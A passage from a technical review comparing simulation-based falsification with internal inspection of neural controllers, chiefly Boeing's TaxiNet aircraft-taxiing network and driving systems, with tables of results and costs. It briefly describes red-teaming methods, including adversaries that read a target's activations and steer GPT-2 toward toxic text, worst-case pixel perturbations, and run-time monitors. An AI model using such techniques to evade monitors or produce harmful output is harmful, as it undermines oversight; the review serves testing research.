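These networks did not run in closed loop, and the test checked each output separately. For a controller, the closest equivalent would be a measure of the states the whole system has visited. If the same reasoning holds, such a measure should guide a falsifier better than neuron coverage does.

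### An opponent that sees the network's activations

Activations helped much more when an adversary could use them during the run. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, trained networks to beat other networks at a simulated football game in which each side controls 11 players. The target network stayed fixed while the adversary learned by reinforcement learning, as in adaptive stress testing. There were four kinds of adversary:

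- The black-box control saw only the game.
- The second kind also saw the probabilities of the target's next actions and the target's estimate of how well it was doing.
- The third saw the game and the activations of the target's last hidden layer.
- The fourth saw all of this information.

Casper and colleagues trained each kind of adversary against 20 targets, for 50 million steps per adversary. All three white-box kinds finished with significantly better scores than the control. The two that saw activations did best, and matched the control's final performance after 5 million steps.

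The amount of exploration cannot explain a tenfold difference, because all four kinds of adversary trained in the same way. However, the activations may have helped for a reason that has little to do with the target's weaknesses. They come from a network that had already trained on this game for 50 million steps, so they give the adversary a ready-made summary of the positions on the pitch, which the control had to learn to extract from images. An adversary that saw another trained player's activations would show how much of the gain comes from this head start, but the experiment did not include one.

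Seeing the target's next action also helps an adversary win without exposing a particular flaw, because even a good player does worse against an opponent who knows its next move. This matters less for falsification, because an opponent without that knowledge could have made the same moves by chance. The run is still a valid counterexample, though it may be one that the target would rarely meet in practice.

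The gains were smaller outside football. Casper and colleagues also trained adversaries to alter the activations of GPT-2, an early language model, so that it produced toxic text. Adversaries that could see the activations did better after 90,000 steps than those that could not, but both performed about equally well after 150,000. In a third experiment, they used adversaries to make the controller of a simulated running robot more resistant to disturbances. White-box adversaries were not clearly better than black-box ones for this purpose.

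Casper and colleagues use the football result to argue that auditors may need white-box access to test a system thoroughly. They also point out that such access usually favours defenders, because developers have it and attackers do not. The experiment supports the first point when testers have a limited budget. It measured only goals and progress with the ball, so it does not show that the white-box adversaries found kinds of failure that black-box ones could never find.

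### Searching only where a wrong classification matters

A tester can also use knowledge of how the system is put together, without examining any activations. Dreossi and colleagues did this for their emergency-braking system, whose camera can produce 256^1,800,000 different pictures. Their method first finds the situations in which a mistake by the image classifier could matter:

1. Replace the classifier with an imaginary one that is always right, and find the combinations of starting speed and distance that are safe.
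2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and do the same.
3. Take the combinations that are safe in step 1 and unsafe in step 2. Dreossi and colleagues call this set the region of uncertainty.
4. Look for pictures from this region that the real classifier gets wrong, and test them on the whole system.

The system uses the classifier only beyond 30 metres, so the region excludes half of the 0 to 60 metre range. The method also excludes cases where the car would crash even with perfect vision, because the classifier does not cause those crashes.

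To search the pictures, Dreossi and colleagues described each one by three numbers: the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested 1,000 evenly spread combinations on AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, and found that it tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, which led them to further counterexamples. At a starting speed of 27 miles per hour, with a stationary car 45 metres ahead in the middle of the road, the robustness was −23.86. When they moved the car to the side and kept the speed and distance the same, the classifier detected it and the robustness rose to 9.09, so the failure to detect the car had caused the collision.

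Dreossi and colleagues did not run an undivided search on the same system, so the size of the saving is unknown. The saving should depend on how many of the classifier's errors are harmless. In a second simulator, where a network had to detect cows on the road, they skipped the first two steps and tested misclassified pictures directly. Most of these pictures led to a collision, so filtering out harmless errors would have saved little.

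The saving, whatever its size, comes from knowing where the classifier fits into the braking system. The method treats the classifier as a black box and samples only its inputs and outputs.

It can also exclude too much, because a classifier that is always wrong is not necessarily the most dangerous one. A classifier that alternates between right and wrong answers might cause a failure that an always-right or always-wrong classifier would not, and step 3 would remove that case from the search. Results from Song and colleagues' fuel system suggest this could happen, because whether the searches could break the system depended on how often it switched between controllers.

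### Rules that predict when a car detector fails

The most direct test of using activations to explain failures gave a negative result. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, looked for rules that describe when a network fails to detect cars correctly. They generated street scenes with the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which gave them the exact weather, time of day, and position, model and colour of every car. They used 950 images per scenario to learn rules such as "the detector fails if the other car is of a certain model and less than 8.84 metres away".

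Kim and colleagues learned the rules with two algorithms, a decision tree and a method that looks for "anchors", which are conditions that are nearly sufficient for a given result. They ran each algorithm once with scene features alone and once with help from the network's activations. For the runs that used activations, they found the pattern of active neurons most typical of failures, then divided the failures by whether they matched it. They hoped the matching group would be more uniform and easier to describe.

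To test a rule, they generated 500 new images that satisfied it. The table shows the percentage of these images that the detector got wrong, so a higher number means the rule describes the failures better.

| Scenario | No rule | Tree, scene only | Tree, with activations | Anchors, scene only | Anchors, with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crossing a traffic island | 34.7 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 87.2 | 67.4 |
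| One car partly hidden by another | 27.7 | 41.8 | 44.9 | 35.7 | 42.2 |
| Three cars merging, with sun glare | 38.3 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 83.4 | 36.5 |
| Car cutting in, another over the centre line | 10.4 | 37.5 | 9.9 | 57.3 | 17.6 |

Using activations improved the result in three of the eight comparisons and made it worse in five. The three improvements were between 2.7 and 6.5 percentage points, and with 500 images per rule, chance could account for most of that. Four of the five losses were between 20 and 47 points. In two cases, the rule learned with activations did no better than no rule.

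The same technique did help with rules for correct detection, raising their precision in six of eight comparisons and lowering it in one. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how many images the patterns matched. The patterns for correct detection matched about 65% of the correct images on average, while those for failure matched at most 27.6% of the failures. In the last scenario, about 100 of the 950 training images were failures, and only about 20 of those failures matched the pattern, so the algorithms had very little to learn from.

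A larger set of failures might therefore change the result. But the low coverage may also mean that the detector fails for several unrelated reasons, each with its own pattern of activations. In that case, a tester would need enough examples of each kind of failure before activations could help describe it, and a falsifier that uses only scene features could find those examples.

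## What happened when both approaches were applied to aircraft taxiing?

On the task of keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centreline, testing found several failures and traced some to visible causes, such as the aircraft's own shadow. Inspection made one network safer in a simplified model of the aircraft but did not explain its errors. The studies used different networks and different definitions of failure, so few of their results are directly comparable.

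### The task and Boeing's TaxiNet

A camera on the aircraft's right wing takes pictures of the runway ahead. From each picture, a neural network estimates the cross-track error p, which is the distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A conventional controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle φ. Several of the studies use this one, with angles in degrees:

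φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the network estimates that the aircraft is 5 metres off the line and pointing 10° away from it, then φ = −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1°, which turns the aircraft back. But if the network misreads the position by a constant 1.5 metres, the aircraft settles 1.5 metres from the centreline, where its estimated position is zero. A constant heading error of 2.5° has about the same effect, because 0.44 × 2.5 / 0.74 ≈ 1.5.

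TaxiNet is an experimental 24-layer network that Boeing developed for this task. Its input is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels. Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Some researchers also use the name for other networks, including one with input images of only 8 by 16 pixels.

### Varying the weather, the time and the starting position

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested Boeing's TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit for falsifying and debugging systems with learned components. Boeing did not tell the team at first which images it had trained the network on. After the first round of tests, the team learned how Boeing had trained the network, trained its own copy and repeated the experiments. The published numbers come from that copy, which behaved much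 like the original.

Each test was a 30-second run in the flight simulator X-Plane. VerifAI set six parameters: the aircraft's sideways position, distance along the runway and heading, plus the cloud type, amount of rain and time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, so Fremont and colleagues relaxed the requirement to let it come within 1.5 metres of the centreline during the first ten seconds and then stay there. This is equivalent to staying within 1.5 metres for the last 20 seconds, so the robustness is 1.5 minus the largest deviation in metres during that period.

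VerifAI includes optimisers, but random sampling was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55% of the time, and it left the runway in 9.1% of runs. To look for causes, Fremont and colleagues plotted robustness against each parameter:

- The aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline in the early morning, probably because of dim light.
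- It veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines.
- Between 2 and 3 pm it did badly under a clear sky, although the pictures were bright and it did very well at noon.

Fremont and colleagues traced the third pattern, the afternoon fluctuations, to the aircraft's own shadow by comparing pictures from different times. The shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make it much fainter. When they reran the clear-sky tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

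They also repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so they could attribute all the failures to the network's errors without examining its activations.

The team then retrained the network on the same number of pictures as before, chosen in three different ways.

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
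|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes near the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from more varied training pictures, which would have helped even without a diagnosis. The extra scenes reduced the problem at the crossing, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres there, and it did worse on the rest of the runway. When the team continued training the second version with 20% more pictures, the success rate rose to 85% if the new pictures were random scenes but fell to 73% if they all showed the crossing, a known point of failure. Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though they note that TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing did not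 intend to deploy.

### The smallest disturbance that steers the aircraft off

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) studied a much smaller network, with 32 ReLU neurons. Its inputs are greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. Each pixel is the average of the 16 brightest pixels in a block of the camera image. A final adjustment gives every image the same average brightness, which makes the network less sensitive to lighting.

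Ordinary tests found no problems. In 400 random runs between 9 am and 3 pm, under four kinds of cloud, the aircraft was never more than 1.015 metres from the centreline after 20 seconds. This does not show that the small network is safer than Boeing's, because these runs left out the early morning and started closer to the centreline and at smaller angles than the tests of Boeing's network.

Julian and colleagues then used adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely path to a failure, defined here as the aircraft moving 10 metres from the centreline. Once a second, the search set a limit on how much each pixel could change and a direction in which to push the steering. A verifier with access to the weights computed the change within that limit that would push the steering farthest in that direction. The search therefore had to choose only one number per step instead of 128.

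The search found no failure when each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by at most 0.027. With a limit of 0.028, it drove the aircraft off the pavement in 26 steps, and with a limit of 0.040, in 11. The method rates the shorter sequence as more likely because it needs fewer disturbances, even though they are larger. With a limit of 0.035, always pushing the aircraft the same way was not enough, so the search turned it right and then sharply left, which a tester would be unlikely to try.

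Access to the weights made a large difference. When the search instead chose the best of 5,000 random disturbances at each step, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres at the 0.035 limit. This search took about the same computing time.

The disturbances had more effect when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When Julian and colleagues replayed the same sequence of disturbances from other points along the runway, the aircraft reached the edge if it crossed in a gap and stayed on the runway if it crossed at a dash. The sequence itself is improbable, because a real puddle or skid mark is unlikely to produce the worst possible pattern of pixels every second. The weakness at the gaps is more useful to know about, because gaps occur all along the runway.

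### A runway marking that looked like the centreline

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, worked out which starting states lead off the runway without simulating a run from each one. Their network takes colour pictures of the same size as TaxiNet's, and failure again means reaching 10 metres from the centreline. For each state x, the method computes

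V(x) = the lowest value of 10 − |p| over the run that starts at x

This is the robustness of "always stay within 10 metres". It depends only on the current state and the next one:

V(x) = the smaller of 10 − |p| now and V(next state)

The simulator therefore needs to draw only one picture for each of about a million states on a grid, and the computer can work backwards from the runway's edges. The results are approximate between grid points and hold only for the lighting in those pictures.

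Chakraborty and Bansal also computed V for an ideal network that always estimates the state correctly. States that were unsafe only with the real network suggested vision errors. In many of these states, the aircraft was near the runway's edge and facing outwards, with little of the runway in view. More were on the right of the centreline than on the left, because the camera on the right wing has a narrower view of the runway from there.

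One unusually large unsafe region was around 110 metres along the runway. In a run from that region, the network mistook a marking on the side strip for the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a patch in the runway's colour, the aircraft taxied normally. The aircraft also stayed on the runway at night, because the marking was too dark for the network to detect. Brightening only the marking in the night pictures increased the position error. At 190 metres along the runway, however, the aircraft left the runway at night but not in the morning, because the centreline was hard to see in the dark.

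The analysis took about 6.5 hours, while simulating a run from every grid state would take an estimated 67.5 days. But a tester could find the marking failure with far fewer runs, since about one random run in 145 hits it. At six seconds per run, that would take about 15 minutes on average. The tester would then have to notice that this failure differed from the others, which is easier on a map of unsafe states. A small test campaign could also miss the failure, since 300 random runs have about a one-in-eight chance of never hitting it.

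### Rules mined from TaxiNet's neurons

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) recorded the activations of the 160 neurons in three layers near the output of Boeing's TaxiNet for 5,554 pictures. They marked each picture by whether the network's estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5°, then used a decision tree to search for combinations of activations that occurred only with wrong estimates. One rule has eight conditions, such as "neuron 85 of the first layer is at most −0.998". It matched 755 of the pictures, all of which the network got wrong.

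Păsăreanu and colleagues used the rules that matched many pictures as a run-time guard. If a new picture matches a rule, the guard discards it and the camera takes another. If the guard discards ten pictures in a row, the system aborts.

The guard rejected 1,983 of 11,108 other pictures, or 18%. On the pictures it accepted, the average position error was 1.07 metres, compared with 1.19 for all pictures, and the average heading error was 6.4°, compared with 7.9°. When the researchers sorted headings into left, straight and right, TaxiNet put 3,333 pictures in the wrong group, and the guard caught only about a third of them.

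To estimate the effect on safety, they built a simplified model with five sideways positions and three headings. At each step, the model draws the network's estimate at random, with probabilities taken from the pictures. Failure means moving more than 8 metres from the centreline or turning more than 35° away from it. Starting on the centreline and pointing straight, the published probabilities imply these chances of failure within ten steps:

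| Failure | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the taxiway | about 8% | about 5% |
| Turning too far | about 10% | about 4.5% |

The guard would probably help less on a real taxiway than in the model. In the model, each new picture has the same independent chance of rejection, so ten rejections in a row are almost impossible (0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million). But if a shadow causes one picture to be rejected, the next picture will probably contain the same shadow. The system would then abort far more often, or it would steer with whichever picture happened to pass.

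The rules also do not explain the errors, because a list of thresholds does not show what in the picture caused them. The error counts were more informative. TaxiNet recognised 96% of left headings but only 52% of right ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may be the reason. Chakraborty and Bansal found a similar asymmetry in their network.

Much of the same team later developed a monitor that needs no access to the network's neurons, described in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023). They used models of the controller and the aircraft to work out which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. The monitor raises an alarm when the network's outputs depart from those sequences. The aircraft's true position is unknown during operation, so the monitor has to reject any sequence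 that could lead to failure from some possible position. As a result, it may reject many harmless sequences.

*VeriX* (2022) comes closer to explaining what a taxiing network responds to, though it uses a simpler network trained for the paper. It identifies the pixels that matter to an estimate and uses a verifier to prove that small changes to the other pixels cannot alter the estimate much. The important pixels were mostly on the centreline. This is reassuring for ordinary pictures, but the network could still respond to a marking that looks like a centreline.

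### Bright and dark pictures

Later work on Boeing's TaxiNet used only the network's outputs to show that lighting strongly affected its accuracy. Watson, Alur and colleagues (*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, 2025) divided Boeing's pictures into bright and dark sets. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright pictures and 54% of the dark ones.

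They built a separate probabilistic model for each kind of light and chained the models together. The table gives the highest possible chance of failure over two periods of 20 steps, if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight.

| Light in the two periods | Highest chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
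| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All pictures pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. The model behind the neuron guard also used pooled pictures, so its failure probabilities probably hide a similar difference. However, Watson and colleagues knew to separate the pictures by brightness, and the method will not reveal the effect of a condition if nobody thinks to separate the pictures by it.

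Another 2025 project, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, uses a different network and a new simulator for the same task, so its results do not apply to Boeing's TaxiNet.

### Proofs about generated pictures

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used a second network to generate the camera's pictures, as in the VNN-COMP car benchmark. They trained this generator on 10,000 simulated pictures to draw an 8-by-16-pixel view of the runway from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two account for variation such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. They then joined the generator to a small taxiing network. The combined network estimates the aircraft's state from the four numbers, so the verifier has to handle only four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

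Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the range of steering angles and all the cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is fairly small. An aircraft that starts within 10° of straight reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably do not have room to turn.

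The generator's training pictures came from a 200-metre stretch of runway, so the proof does not cover the crossing where Boeing's TaxiNet failed. The proof also makes no allowance for added pixel disturbances, so it does not contradict the failures that Julian and colleagues found in a network with the same kind of input. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training picture was from the closest picture the generator could produce, but a small distance is not necessarily harmless. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that the generator's pictures typically differ from held-out ones by 0.041 per pixel. That is of the same order as the 0.028 that was enough to steer an aircraft off the runway, although the generator's errors do not all push the steering in the worst direction.

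Other researchers have applied different methods to the same small-picture task. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) analyses the aircraft's motion without dividing time into steps. *SAVER* (2024) adds random noise to every pixel and estimates the outcome by sampling. Starting 5 metres off the centreline with a heading error of 10°, the aircraft could not get back to within 1 metre of it after 100 metres of taxiing with at least 90% probability.

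Akinwande and colleagues built a better generator, whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. It reduced the typical error to 0.032 with about as many parameters as the 2021 version. They applied their verification method to emergency braking rather than repeating the taxiing proof, which other researchers had already extended. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, searched each cell for a failure, and attempted a proof only if they found none. With an existing generator of greyscale pictures, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464. The best earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. With their own generator of colour pictures, they settled more than 80%. As with taxiing, no formal result connects the generated pictures to a real camera.

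### Did either approach find a failure that the other missed?

| Study | Network | Main finding | What it needed | Cause identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Copy of Boeing's TaxiNet | 45% of runs broke the 1.5-metre requirement | Simulator | Yes. Shadow confirmed by experiment, dim light and runway crossing inferred |
| Julian and colleagues | Small, 8 by 16 pixels | Pixel changes of 0.028 can steer the aircraft off | Simulator and weights | Partly. Gaps between centreline dashes |
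| Chakraborty and Bansal | Separate colour-image network | Map of starting states that lead off the runway | Simulator and equations of motion | Yes. Runway marking confirmed by covering it |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues, neuron rules | Boeing's TaxiNet | Guard lowers the chance of failure in a simplified model | Labelled pictures, activations and a model of the aircraft | No |
| Watson and colleagues | Boeing's TaxiNet | Up to 55% chance of failure in the dark, 3% in bright light | Labelled pictures sorted by light, and a model of the aircraft | Partly. Poor light |
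| Katz and colleagues | Small, 8 by 16 pixels | Proof that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starts | Weights and a picture generator | No failure to explain |

The studies are too different to show that either approach missed a failure the other found. The closest comparison is on Boeing's TaxiNet, where testing identified the shadow, the crossing and the early morning as problems, while the neuron rules did not identify any cause. The rules may still have rejected many pictures with those problems. Running the guard on the failed runs that Fremont and colleagues collected would show whether it rejects such pictures, but neither team reports doing so.

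Inspection alone did not reveal a new way for the aircraft to fail in any of these studies. Julian and colleagues came closest, because their search relied on the network's weights to find failures that random disturbances had missed, but the explanation still came from replaying runs at different points on the runway. The two best-supported explanations, the shadow and the marking, came from changing one thing in the scene and running the aircraft again.

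## What does each approach cost?

If a usable simulator already exists, falsification is probably cheaper than internal inspection. If engineers must build the simulator first, inspection can be cheaper, as long as they have recordings of the controller at work. For both approaches, the total is a fixed cost plus a cost per test. For falsification,

total cost = F + N × (s + a)

Here F is the cost of writing the specification and preparing the simulator, N is the number of simulations, s is the cost of one simulation, and a is the cost of choosing the next input.

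Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call N the primary cost measure in falsification because every candidate input needs an expensive simulation. But two tools with the same N can differ greatly in total cost. F is mostly working hours, which tool comparisons tend to leave out.

### Time spent simulating and time spent searching

*ARCH-COMP 2023 Category Report* (Menghi, Arcaini and colleagues, 2023) gives the share of each tool's running time spent on simulation. For the speed-limit requirement, the share was 100% for random sampling, 98.4% for ForeSee, 73.3% for a Bayesian search and 29.2% for STGEM, which trains two neural networks during the search. The teams used different computers, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

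Simulation took 29.2% of STGEM's total time, so STGEM spent 2.4 seconds on its own calculations for every second of simulation. This overhead matters much less with a slow simulator. For example, if one simulation of the car takes half a second, STGEM adds 1.2 seconds. With a 30-second simulation and the same added time, simulation would account for 96% of the total.

Some tools also need setup work that the competition results exclude. NNFal, which searches a neural surrogate, averaged only 1.5 simulations in its two successful attempts on the speed-limit requirement. As with FlexiFal, that count excludes the simulations used to build the surrogate, and the reported times exclude its training. The results also exclude the hours ATheNA's team spent reverse-engineering each model to write scoring functions.

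### How long does a driving simulation take?

High-fidelity driving simulators take from half a minute to many minutes per test. ARCH-COMP allows up to 1,500 tests per attempt, and the table shows how long that many would take on one machine.

| Simulator and scenario | Average time per test | Time for 1,500 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator, pedestrian crossing | 16 seconds | 7 hours |
| CARLA, pedestrian crossing | 30 seconds | 13 hours |
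| CommonRoad (simple), motorway lane change | 80 seconds | 33 hours |
| BeamNG, motorway lane change | 320 seconds | 133 hours |
| CARLA, longer driving scenarios | 13 minutes | 325 hours |

The last row comes from *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025). Their longest test took over two hours to simulate a few minutes of driving. The CARLA simulator can also behave differently when run twice with the same settings, so testers may have to repeat each test.

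The other rows come from *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), which tested two driving-software systems rather than single neural networks, but its results show the risk of using a faster, simpler simulator. For the pedestrian crossing, the simple simulator gives the software the true positions of obstacles instead of lidar data. In three hours, it ran 663 tests on average and found 17 failures that CARLA confirmed. CARLA ran 360 tests in the same time but found 76 failures. For a car cutting in, the simple simulator found no failures in six searches of at least 600 tests each.

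SimFusion uses both simulators. It trains a classifier to predict whether they will give the same result on a test, and runs the test in CARLA unless they probably will. This raised the average to 247 failures per three-hour search, but collecting the classifier's training data took 7.4 hours. With that time spread over six searches, SimFusion takes 62 seconds per failure. For a single search, it would take about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds with CARLA alone, so the classifier saves time only if it is used for at least two searches.

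Testing in the simple simulator saves resources but also misses failures. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of pedestrian tests that had passed there, 20% failed in CARLA.

### Synthify: replacing the network with a linear formula

Synthify saves time by replacing the controller instead of the simulator. Shi and colleagues developed it after timing the PSY-TaLiRo toolbox (also written Ψ-TaLiRo) on a simulated self-driving car. Running the neural controller took 79% of the search time, while simulating the car took 14%.

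The car must keep its heading η within 90° of the road's direction and its distance d from the centreline below 2 metres. Synthify approximates the network's steering command δ with a formula:

δ = 0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272

The tool then works as follows:

1. It fits the formula by trying many small random changes to the coefficients and moving them towards the changes that bring the output closest to the network's. It needs the network's outputs but not its weights.
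2. It splits the requirement into parts, such as the left and right limits on distance, and picks one to attack. It picks at random 90% of the time, and otherwise takes the part with the lowest robustness so far.
3. It searches for a violation by simulated annealing, with the formula in control of the car.
4. It tests any violating input on the real controller. If the real controller passes, Synthify adjusts the formula using that input and continues.

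Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo's simulated annealing on eight systems and repeated the experiment ten times. Synthify succeeded in all 50 searches on every system.

| System | PSY-TaLiRo's success rate | PSY-TaLiRo, seconds per violation | Synthify, seconds per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole | 99.8% | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| Pendulum | 0% | none found | not compared |
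| Quadcopter | 99.0% | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| Self-driving car | 96.2% | 15.4 | 5.5 |
| Lane keeping | 0% | none found | not compared |
| Line of four cars | 42.0% | 129.2 | 1.0 |
| Line of eight cars | 0% | none found | not compared |
| Oscillator | 99.0% | 6.8 | 1.3 |

Synthify's average success rate was 100%, compared with 54.5% for PSY-TaLiRo, a relative increase of 83.5%. The difference comes almost entirely from four systems, since PSY-TaLiRo succeeded at least 96% of the time on the others.

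The paper also reports that Synthify found a violation 12.8 times faster than PSY-TaLiRo. This figure compares average times over the five systems where PSY-TaLiRo found any violations, and it is high mainly because of one system, the line of four cars. Without that system, Synthify was about three times faster. But the average also leaves out the three systems where PSY-TaLiRo found no violations, and Synthify's advantage was probably greatest on those.

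A faster controller can save only the time the original one used. If the network takes 79% of the search time, replacing it makes each simulation at most 4.7 times faster (1/0.21). If a driving simulator spends 90% of its time on physics and images, the limit is 1.1 times faster. Larger gains require fewer simulations. The formula seems to help with that too, because without it Synthify's success rate fell to 51.7%. Perhaps the formula controls the system less well than the network does, so it fails on more inputs, some of which also make the network fail.

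The check on the real controller removes false alarms, but it cannot find failures that the formula doesn't reproduce. Suppose a network steers well except when the heading is between 20° and 21°, where it turns the wrong way. A linear formula fitted to the network's overall behaviour will miss this error, so it won't guide the search to those headings. Synthify's formulas differed from the networks' outputs by 19% of the output range on average, so they could miss errors like this one.

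Shi and colleagues chose eight of the 15 systems in a benchmark and left out the seven whose controllers had never violated their requirements. This choice also favours easy targets, so the results don't show how well Synthify finds rare failures.

The method does not yet suit controllers that use camera images, which Shi and colleagues call its main limitation. A linear formula for Boeing's TaxiNet, which takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, would have 216,001 coefficients for each output.

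### The computing cost of inspection

Most of the work of inspection comes before the first useful result. Researchers have to record activations, train a probe or sparse autoencoder, and work out what its outputs mean. After that, inspecting another run takes little extra work. Computing the features in Ahmed and colleagues' autoencoder for OpenVLA takes about 67 million multiplications per token, around 1% of what a network with seven billion weights needs.

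Inspection doesn't necessarily avoid the need for simulation, because the recordings it uses often come from simulated runs. For *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 runs of each of 40 LIBERO tasks, or 2,000 runs for each of two vision-language-action policies. They trained 48 autoencoders, one for each combination of 12 layers and four groups of tasks.

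They then had to check that the autoencoders preserved what the robot needs, by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction while the robot worked. π0.5 still succeeded at least 95% of the time. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68% to 35% at the best layer and to almost zero at the other three, even though the reconstructions there captured at least 91% of the variation in the activations. At ten runs per task, checking 12 layers took 4,800 runs, more than the original recording took.

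Other papers give figures for training time or data:

- *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports 24 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to train an autoencoder for a language model, and 12 hours on two smaller processors for a vision model.
- *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) used 500 robot runs to train an autoencoder with 2,048 features.
- *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) reports about 20 minutes per probe on one graphics processor. All its reported probes took about 80 hours, out of roughly 1,500 for the whole project.

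### Labels, failed runs and expert time

Labelling features by hand could take far longer than computing them. At five minutes per feature, labelling the 120 features that Swann and colleagues sampled would take ten hours. Labelling all 16,384 features of Ahmed and colleagues' OpenVLA autoencoder would take 1,365 hours, or about 34 working weeks.

Automatic labels avoid this work but limit what researchers can find. Jin and colleagues look for points where the arm's path changes direction, group similar ones into events, and rank features by how their activity changes around each event. Nobody has to label the features, but this method can miss an object slipping from the gripper if the arm's path stays the same.

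Monitors trained on failures also require collecting failed runs, which takes more runs in total when the controller fails less often. MIND used 198 failed runs of π0.5 in simulation. Collecting that many takes about 660 runs at the 30% failure rate that Ahmed and colleagues created by moving objects, and would take about 19,800 at a failure rate of 1%. Some monitors, such as ThirdEye and the progress probe, need no failed runs.

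Ahmed and colleagues report their data in detail but don't say how much computing time or how many working hours they used, so expert time is the hardest part of the cost to estimate.

### What access does each approach need?

An outside tester can falsify a controller without seeing its weights, but must be able to run it in closed loop. A sealed program connected to a simulator is enough for ordinary falsification. Synthify needs slightly more access, because the tester must also be able to replace the controller with the formula.

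Inspection requires the weights, or at least software that exposes the activations. Outsiders can inspect OpenVLA because its weights are public, but they would need the manufacturer's cooperation to inspect a private driving network. Verification also requires the weights, and network size still limits it.

However, an outside tester may have no good simulator of the vehicle, while the manufacturer may have both the simulator and the weights.

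### An example budget

Suppose a team wants to examine a camera-based driving controller that fails in 1% of random simulated scenarios. An engineer's hour costs $100, a machine-hour costs $2, and each simulation takes 30 seconds. The simulator is ready to use. These figures and the working hours below are invented.

Falsification takes the team 40 hours of writing requirements and reviewing counterexamples, plus 3,000 simulations. Inspection takes 80 hours of preparing recordings, naming features and checking the names. It also takes 20,000 simulations to collect about 200 failures, and another 1,000 to test the team's interpretations by clamping features.

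| Cost | Falsification | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' time | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Simulations | $50 | $350 |
| Training an autoencoder for 24 hours | none | $48 |
| Total | $4,050 | $8,398 |

Machine time is less than 5% of the total for either approach, so the hours that papers omit matter far more than the computing times they report.

The result depends on the assumption that the simulator already exists. If building it takes 500 hours, falsification costs $54,050. Inspection could then use recorded drives instead of simulations, if they contain enough failures, and would cost about $8,048. Under these assumptions, inspection becomes cheaper once the simulator takes more than about 40 hours to prepare. For comparison, von Stein and Elbaum needed about 80 hours just to adapt an existing falsification tool to openpilot's network. But without a simulator, the team could not test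 its interpretations in closed loop.

The cost of collecting failures also depends on how often the controller fails. If it fails once in 10,000 scenarios, collecting 200 failures by random simulation costs about $33,000, while finding one costs about $170. A team that wants to train a monitor on such a controller's failures would do better to find them with a falsifier, although the monitor may then miss kinds of failure that the falsifier did not find.

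## What does each approach miss?

Falsification misses failures that its specification doesn't cover, that its simulator doesn't reproduce, or that occur only on inputs outside the range it searches. Internal inspection misses failures that depend on parts of the system outside the network, and failures that show up in the network in a form nobody can interpret. Some deliberately planted flaws can escape both methods.

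### Harm that no requirement forbids

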